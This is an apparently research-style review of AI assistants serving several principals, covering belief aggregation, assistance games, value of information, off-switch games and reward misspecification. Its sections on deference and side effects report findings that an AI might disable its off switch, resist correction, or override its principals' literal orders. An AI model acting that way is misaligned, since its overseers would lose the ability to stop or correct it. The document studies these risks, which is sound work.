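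In one run, every move succeeded. The agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplies the odds in the first principal's favour by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight multiply them by about 6. In another run, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2. Under this rule, a principal who is completely certain of something loses all influence if it proves false.

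Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would have expected from each position the agent reached. For each position, they averaged the rewards from 100 simulations in which the world worked as that principal believed. In the first run, the second principal's expected reward held up until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. In the slippery run, the first principal could see after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

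Two runs on one small grid illustrate the theorem but give little idea of how the method would work elsewhere. In the published NIPS (2018) reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, one reviewer objected that this wasn't reinforcement learning, because the agent had both models in advance and only had to plan. Another pointed out that using the method requires knowing the principals' beliefs, which people may be unwilling or unable to state precisely enough.

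### What Alice and Bob must know about each other

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs when they set up the robot and that neither wants to change their mind as a result. Otherwise the bet may depend on one of them lacking information that the other has. If Alice learns that Bob expects a green cake because he has spoken to the baker, she should no longer be 90% sure of red. Critch suggests that she might accept a lower starting weight in exchange for what Bob knows.

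This is a demanding assumption. The economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities are common knowledge between them, then the revised probabilities must be equal. So if Alice and Bob satisfy the assumption and still disagree, they must have started with different probabilities, because different evidence alone can't explain the disagreement.

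*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example of how people can go wrong when they haven't shared what they know. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both say odd. Someone would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other person's ball is probably black. The observer can therefore work out that both balls were white, so the total is even. Both people reasoned correctly from what they knew, but they are wrong, and each would switch to even after hearing the other's answer. A robot that acted on their first answers would make the same mistake, so it should help its principals share what they know before it treats any disagreement between them as settled.

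### Keeping to the deal

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob expects 0 rather than 27, while a split would give him 20. If he can switch the robot off before it serves the cake, he has a good reason to threaten to do so. If both people know that the loser can always force a split, the bet is worth only 20 to each of them, the same as splitting. They gain the extra 7 only if the loser can't back out, which is a problem for a designer who also wants each owner to be able to stop the robot.

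Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must remain willing to honour the contract after they know who has won, and leave it to future work to model principals who keep some control over the agent. This matters in the frozen lake, where the second principal's expectations collapsed while the agent was still on its way to goal 1 and there might have been time to interfere. One of the NIPS reviewers doubted that people would agree to such a policy, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

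### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even if Alice and Bob would both keep to the deal, it isn't clear how much their agreement should count for. They both want the bet only because they disagree about the cake, and their probabilities can't both be right.

Mongin uses the term spurious unanimity for cases where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, an international organisation is willing to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour if the people of the poor country want it. Some of them dislike the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. The others value the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without changing how they live. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build, because an observer who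 defers to people's preferences has to consider their reasons too, and here the reasons conflict. For the same reason, he doesn't think the organisation is committed to refusing.

In Leonard Savage's standard theory of subjective expected utility, a rational person assigns a single probability to each event and a single utility to each outcome. Mongin shows that if two such people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree on how to rank infinitely many pairs of plans, but for opposite reasons.

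He connects this with an impossibility theorem. Under some technical conditions, an observer who satisfies Savage's axioms and respects unanimous strict preferences has to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. With the stronger Pareto principle, which also covers indifference, no such observer exists. Critch and Russell's robot avoids the problem by departing from Savage's axioms. It puts more value on Alice having the cake when the cake is red, although neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour.

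Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep the axioms and weaken the Pareto principle instead. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each will fight only if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. Both are that sure, so at least one of them must be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues require society to be indifferent between two options when everyone is indifferent between them, but only if everyone also agrees on the relevant probabilities. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities.

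A robot that averaged Alice's and Bob's beliefs equally would think the cake had a 50% chance of being red. By that belief the bet is worth 15 to each of them, so a robot that also weighted their utilities equally would split the cake. In the example with a cake every day, the robot could still learn from whoever predicts better by applying Bayes' rule to the averaged beliefs. Each cake would shift the robot's forecasts towards the better predictor's by the same factors as in the theorem. The weights on utilities would stay the same, so Bob would lose influence over the forecasts but keep his half of the cake.

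Averaging also has problems when people have private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the restricted principle can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they knew. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the principle would already know enough to pool their information.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test, which doesn't require knowing anyone's beliefs. If everyone prefers an exchange, it passes when they would all still prefer it under some single belief, whether or not anyone holds that belief. For example, Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30% but can afford the risk, so he puts up the money in return for half the profit. Their deal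 passes because both would accept it under either belief. The cake bet fails. If the chance of red is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, so Alice would prefer it to a split only if p were above 2/3, and Bob only if p were below 1/3.

This argument still allows the robot to settle bets. The duel article argues only that the gentlemen's agreement doesn't justify society in endorsing the duel, not that the duel shouldn't happen. If two adults know they disagree and ask a robot to hold the stakes, the choice is theirs. A robot is much harder to defend if it places the bet for them because its designer aimed for Pareto-optimality, when they only asked for a way to share a cake. Critch and Russell suggest making such bets explicit when principals negotiate a contract, which would at least let Alice and Bob turn this one down.

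### Later work

Economists have proposed several other ways to combine conflicting beliefs. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) lets society keep a set of weighted averages of people's probabilities instead of choosing one. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* applies the Pareto principle only to beliefs that society can consider reasonable, and again arrives at separate averages for beliefs and utilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), however, studies people who leave some options unranked because they consider several probabilities possible. It shows that a variant of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting these people's tastes, even if they all share the same set of probabilities.

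*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a disagreement between a principal and an agent, who have different models of how actions change the world. The principal has to infer the agent's model to design a suitable contract. Critch and Russell's robot does not have to infer Alice and Bob's beliefs or utility functions, because it has them from the start.

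## Learning what each principal wants while acting

Most assistants have to learn what their principals want while already working for them. Being able to learn gives an assistant a reason to ask questions, which fixed weights never do.

Suppose Bob hasn't said how urgent his work is. Plan Y is worth 16 to him if it is urgent and 4 if it isn't, and the assistant thinks these are equally likely. Everything else is as in the main example, and the assistant maximises the sum. If it has to act at once, it picks Z, which gives 12, because X and Y each give 10 on average. If it can ask Bob first, it picks Y when he says the work is urgent and Z when he says it isn't, which gives (16 + 12)/2 = 14 on average. The assistant should therefore ask if the delay or annoyance would reduce the sum by less than 2.

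An assistant that replaced Bob's two possible rewards for Y, 16 and 4, with their average of 10 would choose Z, which is worth 12, and have no reason to ask him. Asking is useful only if some answer would change the choice. If Y were worth either 11 or 9 to Bob, the assistant would pick Z regardless. The answer also has to be reliable enough. If Bob is right with probability q, then after he says 16, Y is worth 4 + 12q on average, which is more than 12 only if q is above two-thirds. At q = 0.8, asking raises the expected reward by 0.8.

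*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this calculation to assistants built on language models. The agent samples several possible questions from a language model and estimates the reward from acting on the answer to each, minus a penalty for asking. It then compares the best of these estimates with the expected reward from acting immediately. Ignoring the penalty, asking is never worse than acting immediately, provided the agent considers enough possible actions. The agent plans only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together.

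When there are several principals, the question may not benefit all of them. If the assistant acts at once, Alice and Bob get 6 each. If it asks, Bob gets 11 on average, but Alice gets 6 half the time and nothing otherwise, so she would rather it didn't ask. If the assistant maximizes the minimum of their payoffs, the question is worth nothing, because Y leaves Alice with 0 however much Bob values it. Free information can't hurt a rational agent as measured by its own objective, but it can leave individual principals worse off.

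### Keeping options open

Sometimes the assistant has to decide what to do before it gets an answer. Suppose Alice's half-finished draft takes up space on a shared computer. Deleting it would make Y worth 3 more to Bob but would rule out X and Z for good. If the assistant will never hear from Bob, it should delete the draft, since Y is then worth 13 on average and Z only 12. If it will hear from him before work starts, it should wait, because it can still delete the draft if he says 16, which gives 19, and otherwise choose Z, which gives 12, for an average of 15.5.

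The difference of 2.5 is the option value of keeping the draft. Only Bob would benefit from deleting it, and the assistant keeps it for now because it may later learn that a plan requiring the draft is better.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general version. Their agent learns the true reward function at some later time and can find out nothing about it before then. Until that time, its best policy balances the average reward it collects against how well it could pursue each candidate reward function from the state it ends up in. If the agent has the same probability p of learning the answer at every step, it should act as if its reward in state s were

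(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*_R(s)],

where V*_R(s) is the best return it could achieve from s under R, and the averages run over the candidates. It should also discount the future by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. When p is zero, only the average reward is left, as with an assistant that can't learn. For a practical case, Turner and colleagues describe a driver without a passenger, who waits somewhere convenient for a range of likely customers.

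Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that an agent can't resolve all its uncertainty before it starts. A household robot, for example, shouldn't have to learn how to paint the walls before it bakes a cake. They would let the agent begin a plan that might close off options, then pause and ask before the step that would do so. To find that step, they calculate how much an action lowers the best achievable return under each candidate reward function, compared with doing nothing, and average the losses. The loss from deleting the draft is 0 if Y is worth 16 to Bob. If Y is worth 4, the loss is 5, because the assistant gets 7 instead of 12. The average loss is 2.5, the same as the option value.

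This gives Alice limited protection, because the assistant deletes her draft once Bob says 16. It would have deleted the draft immediately if it had known his answer. An agent that keeps its own options open can also become harder to control. Turner and colleagues warn that it might stop people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach easily.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) puts acting and learning into a single model, now usually called an assistance game. The two players, a human and a robot, both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot doesn't need a separate rule for when to ask or wait, because it does so whenever this raises its expected reward.

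Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when a robot is watching, acting as one would alone is generally not the best strategy, because a person can do better by teaching the robot. This makes the person's behaviour harder to interpret. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with other goals. If Bob points at the clock only when his work is urgent, the robot can infer urgency from the gesture, but it can't if he always points at the clock. Earlier experiments had about ten possible reward settings or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

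In the multi-principal version by Fickinger and colleagues, each of N humans has a private reward function, and the robot maximises W(R₁, …, R_N), where W is a social welfare function. The humans no longer share the robot's objective, because each wants a high return for themselves, and this may give them a reason to mislead the robot. Even recent theory mostly leaves out this problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, gives performance guarantees for one human and one assistant.

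### Welfare first, then averages

After observing several people, a robot usually has a posterior over their reward functions and has to turn it into a policy. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the robot can apply the welfare function to each possible combination of rewards, average the results weighted by their probabilities, and plan as if this average were a known reward function. The resulting policy has the highest expected return over all the tasks the robot might be facing. As with an assistant unsure whether to serve Alice or Bob, only the average matters if the robot can learn nothing more, because the welfare function has already turned each combination into a single reward function.

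If W is a sum, the assistant can average each person's rewards over its uncertainty before applying W and get the same result. If W is the minimum, the order matters. In the variant, Z is worth 4 to each person. Suppose there is also a plan V that is worth 10 to one person and 2 to the other, but the assistant can't tell who gets which. Averaging first makes V worth 6 to each, so the assistant picks V, even though one person will get only 2. Applying the minimum first gives V a score of 2, so the assistant picks Z.

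The robot needs to know how the principals' rewards are related. Suppose V is worth 10 or 2 to each of two principals, with equal probability. The lower of their two rewards averages 6 if they always agree about V, 4 if their tastes are independent, and 2 if they always disagree. Each principal's own average is 6 in all three cases, so a robot that knew only those averages couldn't tell the cases apart.

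The robot's choice also depends on whether the welfare function applies to the rewards in each state or to each person's total. Suppose the robot works for two days in the variant and uses the minimum as its welfare function. Alternating between X and Y gives each person 10 in total, and choosing Z twice gives each of them 8, so both people would prefer to alternate. But someone gets 0 on each day of the alternating plan, so a robot that applies the minimum day by day chooses Z twice. Fickinger and colleagues apply welfare to the rewards in each state in their original model, but later apply it to each person's total over a whole course of events, which favours alternating.

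Policies with random outcomes, such as the coin toss in the variant, raise a similar question about whether to average before or after applying the welfare function. Under the product, the toss wins if the designer averages each person's return first, and Z wins if the designer applies the function to each outcome first. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the two methods lead to the same policies if the function is linear but to very different ones if it isn't. *AETDICE* (2026) gets the same result for a similar choice between a mixture of two lopsided actions and a middle one. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends averaging first for policies that run many times and applying the welfare function first when a single run matters most.

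That advice makes sense for luck, which tends to even out over many runs, but not for uncertainty about rewards. If V suits Alice and not Bob, it will suit Alice every time, and Bob will never catch up.

### What demonstrations leave out

Fickinger and colleagues also asked how well a robot can serve several people who are completely honest. They used a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between a fixed set of options, or "arms". Each human knows what every arm is worth to them. In each round, the robot either picks an arm itself or lets one of the humans pick, and it sees which arm the human chooses but not the reward. Its regret is the total welfare it loses by not using the best arm from the start. An explore-then-commit robot lets the humans choose for a while, then settles on one arm permanently.

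If the humans never make mistakes, such a robot has zero regret with one human, but with several its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

When Alice is the only principal in the main example, she always shows X. The robot copies her and loses nothing, even though it never learns how much she prefers X to Z. With both principals, Alice always shows X and Bob always shows Y, so nobody shows Z, although it is the best plan by the sum. A robot that settles on X or Y gets 10 a day instead of 12, so it loses 200 over a hundred days.

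The robot can't tell from these demonstrations whether to use Z, however it analyzes them, because Alice and Bob behave in exactly the same way in the variant where Z is worth only 4 to each. In that variant, using Z is a mistake, because it yields 8 a day instead of 10. If the robot uses Z half the time, it loses 1 a day in both situations, and any other proportion does worse in one of them. Occasional mistakes by Alice and Bob would eventually reveal what Z is worth to them, as they do with comparisons, but it is much faster to ask each person to choose between Z and a coin toss between X and Y.

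How much the robot must ask also depends on the welfare function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a group in which everybody is indifferent between two options from a group split evenly between people with strong opposite preferences, because both groups' answers split evenly. This doesn't matter for the sum of utilities, which treats the two groups alike. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that one comparison from each of many people is enough to find an option that is nearly the best by the sum, if everyone's utility is a weighted sum of features and everyone's weights have the same overall size. A welfare function that depends on how much people differ needs more comparisons per person, but under mild conditions two are enough to reveal the whole distribution of preferences.

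These results depend on preferences having a simple form. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) considers two people who are each either satisfied with an outcome or not, and never less satisfied when they get more of something. Without further assumptions, the information needed to find an outcome that exactly maximises the sum can grow exponentially with the number of things they care about.

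### Whose feedback to collect

An assistant with thousands of principals can't ask everyone every question, and its choice of whom to ask affects whose wishes it understands. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses both the questions and the respondents in each round, within a fixed budget, and fills in missing answers using the responses of similar people. The goal is an accurate picture of the group as a whole.

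In October 2026, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, added a welfare function to the choice. They want to train a language model on many people's preferences between pairs of responses. Before training, the same model guesses every answer, and the budget then pays for people's real answers to 20% of the comparisons. A person's utility, U, is 1 minus the average squared error of the answers attributed to them in the training data. The method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), repeatedly picks the comparison that adds most to estimated welfare, which is approximately proportional to

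(expected reduction in error) × (the person's weight) × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

With ρ = 1, the method maximises a weighted sum. Lower values of ρ favour people whose preferences the data represents badly. At ρ = −5, the same reduction in error counts about 1.6 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.77 as for someone with 0.87. The designer can also give a target group extra weight. The true answers are unknown in advance, so WAPA uses three other language models to estimate how wrong each guess is.

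The main tests used four collections of synthetic preferences for invented people from different parts of the world, with a random tenth of them as the target group. The results for the Africa collection, as percentages, were typical:

| Method | Average utility | Worst-represented tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real answers | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
| Random choice of comparisons | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
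| WAPA, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
| WAPA, double weight for target group, ρ = −5 | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |

Doubling the target group's weight while keeping ρ at 1 raised the group's utility by 9 to 10 points across the four collections, but used over a third of the question budget on a tenth of the people. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced that gain but left more questions to ask everyone else.

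Ding and colleagues then trained models on the data. With double weight for the target group and ρ = −5, WAPA achieved 75–86% of the improvement in average utility that would come from replacing all the guesses with real answers. BAL-PM, a rival method that ignores welfare, achieved 50–59%. However, the choice of welfare function had little effect on the trained models. In the two collections where they compared four settings, no measure of utility for people in the training data differed by more than 0.13 points between settings, while WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37. The improvement therefore came mostly from picking informative comparisons, and much less from deciding whose preferences deserve priority.

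Thirteen human raters also ranked the models' responses by how well they suited the invented people. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, almost the same as the 2.31 for the model trained on all the real answers, but that model came first more often (38% against 27%). Those answers all came from existing datasets, so the study didn't test what happens when an assistant questions people.

WAPA also measures how accurately the data represents someone, not how well an assistant serves them. If the assistant were unsure whether Z was worth 5 or 7 to Alice, asking her would improve its accuracy, but it would choose Z with either answer.

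### Whom to defer to

People can also give an assistant information by stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a robot three choices. It can carry out an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only if U isn't negative. Compared with the better of the other two choices, waiting gains the robot

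Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) ).

This is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the assistant proposes Y, and does Z instead if someone stops it. Measured by the sum, Y is 4 better than Z if Y is worth 16 to Bob, and 8 worse if Y is worth 4 to him. So Δ is the smaller of ½ × 4 and ½ × 8, which is 2. This is the same as the value of asking Bob, since deferring is in effect another way of asking him.

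The argument requires the robot to treat the human's decision as evidence about U. If it expected the human to press the off switch at random, it could never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. The human also has to be competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

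They leave adding a second human to future work. The rational human in their game presses the switch only when this serves the robot's objective, but Alice and Bob each look after their own interests. The table gives the expected sum if the assistant proposes Y, with Z as the fallback. In the last column, Y is worth 14 or 8 to Bob instead of 16 or 4.

| Who can stop Y | Y worth 16 or 4 to Bob | Y worth 14 or 8 to Bob |
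|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the assistant picks the best plan itself) | 12 | 12 |
| Alice | 12 | 12 |
| Bob | 14 | 11 |
| Either of them alone | 12 | 12 |
| Only both together | 14 | 11 |

Alice always stops Y, because it would give her nothing instead of 6. Bob stops it only if it is worth less than 6 to him. If Y could be worth either 16 or 4 to Bob, his choice always maximizes the sum, so the assistant does better by deferring to him. If it could be worth either 14 or 8, he always lets it go ahead, even though Z would give a higher sum when Y is worth 8, so the assistant does better by not giving him the choice.

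Even a perfectly rational Bob therefore makes choices that are predictably wrong when judged by the sum. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. With several principals, the same reasoning can justify overruling someone who knows exactly what they want. This is worrying in a safety device, because people need the switch most when the assistant's estimates are wrong.

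Letting either person stop the assistant seems the best rule when the fallback is harmless. It gives up a gain of 2 in the first column, but it doesn't rely on the assistant's estimates of anyone's reward. It is a bad rule when stopping is dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of a system that runs a city's electrical grid and shuts it down because one person says so. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats whose interests take precedence as partly a governance question, and distinguishes an agent that defers to legitimate principals from one that obeys anybody. Uncertainty about rewards gives an assistant a reason to defer, but someone else has to decide who the legitimate principals are.

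Deference can fail even with one principal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI system can always defer to a rational human who knows everything relevant, but may have a reason to disable its off switch when each of them sees only part of the situation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the system's model of the possible rewards can also remove its reason to obey. For instance, if a programming mistake made the assistant certain that Y was worth at least 12 to Bob, it would expect to gain nothing by letting anyone stop it.

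## Conflicting evidence and misspecified rewards

An assistant that learns what people want can receive contradictory evidence. A woman at a café, for example, says she wants avocado toast but nearly always orders cake. Her words alone would make the assistant confident that she wants toast, and her orders alone would make it just as confident that she wants cake. At least one of these conclusions comes from misspecification, a false assumption about how her words or choices relate to her wishes. The assistant then has two conflicting reward functions, as it would with two principals, and researchers have proposed ways to hedge between them.

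### How Bayes' rule goes wrong

Several sources of evidence are normally better than one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources can rule out reward functions that the other can't, the two together leave less doubt than either alone. The standard way to combine sources is to take each candidate reward function, multiply together the probability of each piece of evidence under that function, and divide by the total across all candidates so that the results add up to 1.

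Suppose the café also serves pasta, and the assistant starts by considering all three dishes equally likely to be what the woman wants.

| What she wants | Probability of her words | Probability of her orders | Product | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 16% |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.000098 | 16% |
| Pasta | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 67% |

The assistant ends up two-thirds sure that she wants pasta, which she has never mentioned or ordered. All three products are tiny, so this mixture of words and orders was very unlikely whatever she wanted. That strongly suggests the assistant's model is wrong, but dividing by the total removes this evidence. The answer also depends on small probabilities that nobody knows accurately. If both values of 0.0001 were 0.001, the probability of pasta would fall to 17%. If only the value for her words were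 0.001, cake would be the most likely, at 66%. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give this as their reason for not using Bayes' rule when two learned rewards conflict.

More evidence doesn't solve the problem. If the woman repeats the same words and the same pattern of orders, the assistant's credence in pasta rises to 89%. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that when the model is wrong, the posterior settles on the candidate whose predictions come closest to the data, even if no candidate is right, and that its margins of error become unreliable.

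One remedy Jewson reviews is to raise the probabilities of the evidence to a power below 1, so that the evidence counts for less. With a power of one half, pasta drops to 50% but still ranks first, because this flattens the probabilities without changing their order. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm with "situational confidence", which learns less from a person's input when none of its candidate reward functions explains that input well. The method can fail if a wrong candidate explains the input fairly well, as pasta does here. This is more likely with a longer list of candidates.

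Another remedy is to use a model that allows for unreliable evidence. Suppose the assistant allows a 5% chance, separately for each source, that the source is uninformative and equally likely to point to any of the three dishes. It then assigns probabilities of 48% each to cake and toast and 4% to pasta. With an allowance of 1%, the figures are 46%, 46% and 7%, so the exact allowance matters little. In both cases, Bayes' rule leaves the assistant sensibly uncertain. This approach is harder to apply to a task with many features, where people's errors follow patterns that the designer hasn't thought of.

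Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification of the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), lists some ways people differ from the standard models. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have plenty of evidence against both assumptions. A learner also can't easily infer a person's biases and wishes together from the same behaviour, since many combinations of the two fit it equally well.

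*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more reassuring result. If a demonstrator acts on a slightly wrong idea of the task, the learner's inferred reward carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own. But this result assumes that a reward function close to the true one explains the behaviour, whereas Skalse and Abate warn about cases where a small mistake about how people behave leads the learner to a reward function far from the true one.

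### A stated reward as evidence

A designer can also write down the wrong reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with dirt and grass, and it works. Later the robot encounters lava, which she hadn't considered, and drives into it because her reward function doesn't penalise it.

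Their proposal is to treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one, and to trust it only for the kind of environment in which the designer tested it. They assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the test environment:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · the true return, in the test environment, of a robot that follows the stated reward).

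The number β measures how good the designer is at this. From the formula and some initial probabilities, the robot can infer a posterior over the true reward. The test maps contain no lava, so the true value of lava has no effect on the formula, and the robot remains as unsure about it as it was at the start. But it learns that the designer prefers dirt to grass, because that preference affected the behaviour she saw.

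The exact calculation is difficult because it requires comparing the stated reward with every other reward the designer could have written. The robot can approximate it by working out how it would behave in the test environment, pretending that the designer demonstrated this behaviour β times, and using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small grid maps. The designer wrote the reward for maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robots were then tested on maps that were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally, even when they had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained without examples of lava, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

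The robots avoided lava only because they also planned cautiously, judging each route by the worst reward in a sample from the posterior. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that maximised expected reward would act only on the mean of the posterior, like an assistant with fixed weights. If good and bad values for lava were equally likely, the mean would be zero and the robot would drive straight across. Caution also has a drawback, since it makes the robot avoid a pot of gold as well as lava.

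Inverse reward design starts from a single stated reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends it to designers who write a separate reward function for each environment, and treats each function as an observation of the same true reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues address the case where two of these observations conflict.

### What a good mixture of two rewards needs

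Krasheninnikov and colleagues start with two reward functions from different sources, each given as a list of feature weights. They want a probability distribution over the true reward that an agent can use to choose actions, ask questions and avoid closing off options. They propose four requirements:

1. The distribution should include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other. If each source got a few weights wrong independently, one of these mixes is likely to be correct.
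2. It should include all the trade-offs between features that lie between the two sources.
3. It should be informative, so that if both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution lead to it too.
4. It should be balanced, so that the behaviours the two sources lead to come up about equally often.

They illustrate the second requirement with an assistant that books a flight. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. The traveller says she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant translates into a reward function that values an hour at $9. She has usually booked cheap flights in the past, which gives a second reward function that values an hour at about 11 cents. The first function selects the fastest flight and the second selects the cheapest. But the $2 flight is best if an hour is worth between 25 cents and $1.33 to her,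 and the $6 flight is best if it is worth between $1.33 and $3. An assistant that considered only the two reward functions would have no reason to ask about the $2 or the $6 flight.

The third requirement has strong, medium and weak versions. In the strong version, if both sources lead to the same average amount of some feature, every reward in the distribution must also lead to that amount, even if the sources differ on everything else. The medium version applies only when the two sources lead to the same average amounts of all features. The weak version applies only when every feature-by-feature mix of the two sources also leads to those amounts.

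The first requirement conflicts with the third because the more a designer trusts what the sources have in common, the less protection the robot has against errors they share. If both sources lead a household robot to wash dishes with soap, an informative distribution lets the robot use soap without asking. But if both sources are wrong about soap, the robot will be certain that it should use soap when it shouldn't.

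### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the two rewards lead to instead of mixing their weights. It produces each sample from the distribution in three steps:

1. Draw a mixing share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs in the environment. In each run, the simulated agent follows the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise, with occasional mistakes.
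3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that would explain the whole set of runs as the work of a single agent.

Suppose the first reward favours cake, the second favours toast, and seven of ten simulated runs end with cake. In the simplest case of a single noisy choice with β = 1, the third step produces a reward function that values cake 0.85 more than toast, since an agent with that reward chooses cake 70% of the time. Repeating all three steps with new values of b gives the full distribution.

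Theorem 1 describes the behaviour that results. Write F₁ and F₂ for the feature expectations of agents that follow the first and second reward. An agent that follows any reward function in the MIRD distribution, with the same level of noise as in the simulation, has feature expectations

αF₁ + (1 − α)F₂, for some α between 0 and 1.

The result holds because the simulated runs have this mixture of features by construction, apart from sampling error, and the inverse reinforcement learning method always finds a reward function whose behaviour matches the runs' average features. So if both sources lead to the same amount of some feature, every reward in the distribution leads to that amount too, which is the strong version of the third requirement.

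By Theorem 2, the worst true return from following any reward in the distribution equals the lower of the true returns from following the two original rewards. This is because the true reward is a weighted sum of features, so the return from a mixture is a weighted average of those two returns and can't be below both. In the café example, the assistant therefore does no worse than if it had followed the less accurate of its two guesses about the woman.

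Both theorems are about an agent that picks one reward function from the distribution and follows it. They don't cover an agent that maximises the average of all the reward functions, which may behave unlike an agent that follows any single one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also propose a variant, MIRD-IF (for "independent features"). Its second step simulates agents that follow any of the feature-by-feature mixes, not just the two original rewards. This meets the first two requirements but weakens the third.

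They compare both versions with five simpler methods. The additive method adds the two reward functions using fixed weighting and treats the result as certain. The Gaussian method assumes each source equals the true reward plus normally distributed noise. A third method takes random weighted averages of the two original rewards, and a fourth does the same with all the feature-by-feature mixes. The fifth, uniform points, gives each of these mixes the same probability.

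| Method | Strongest version of informativeness met | Feature-by-feature mixes | Intermediate trade-offs | Balanced behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Medium | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Averages of the two rewards | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Averages of the mixes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
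| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

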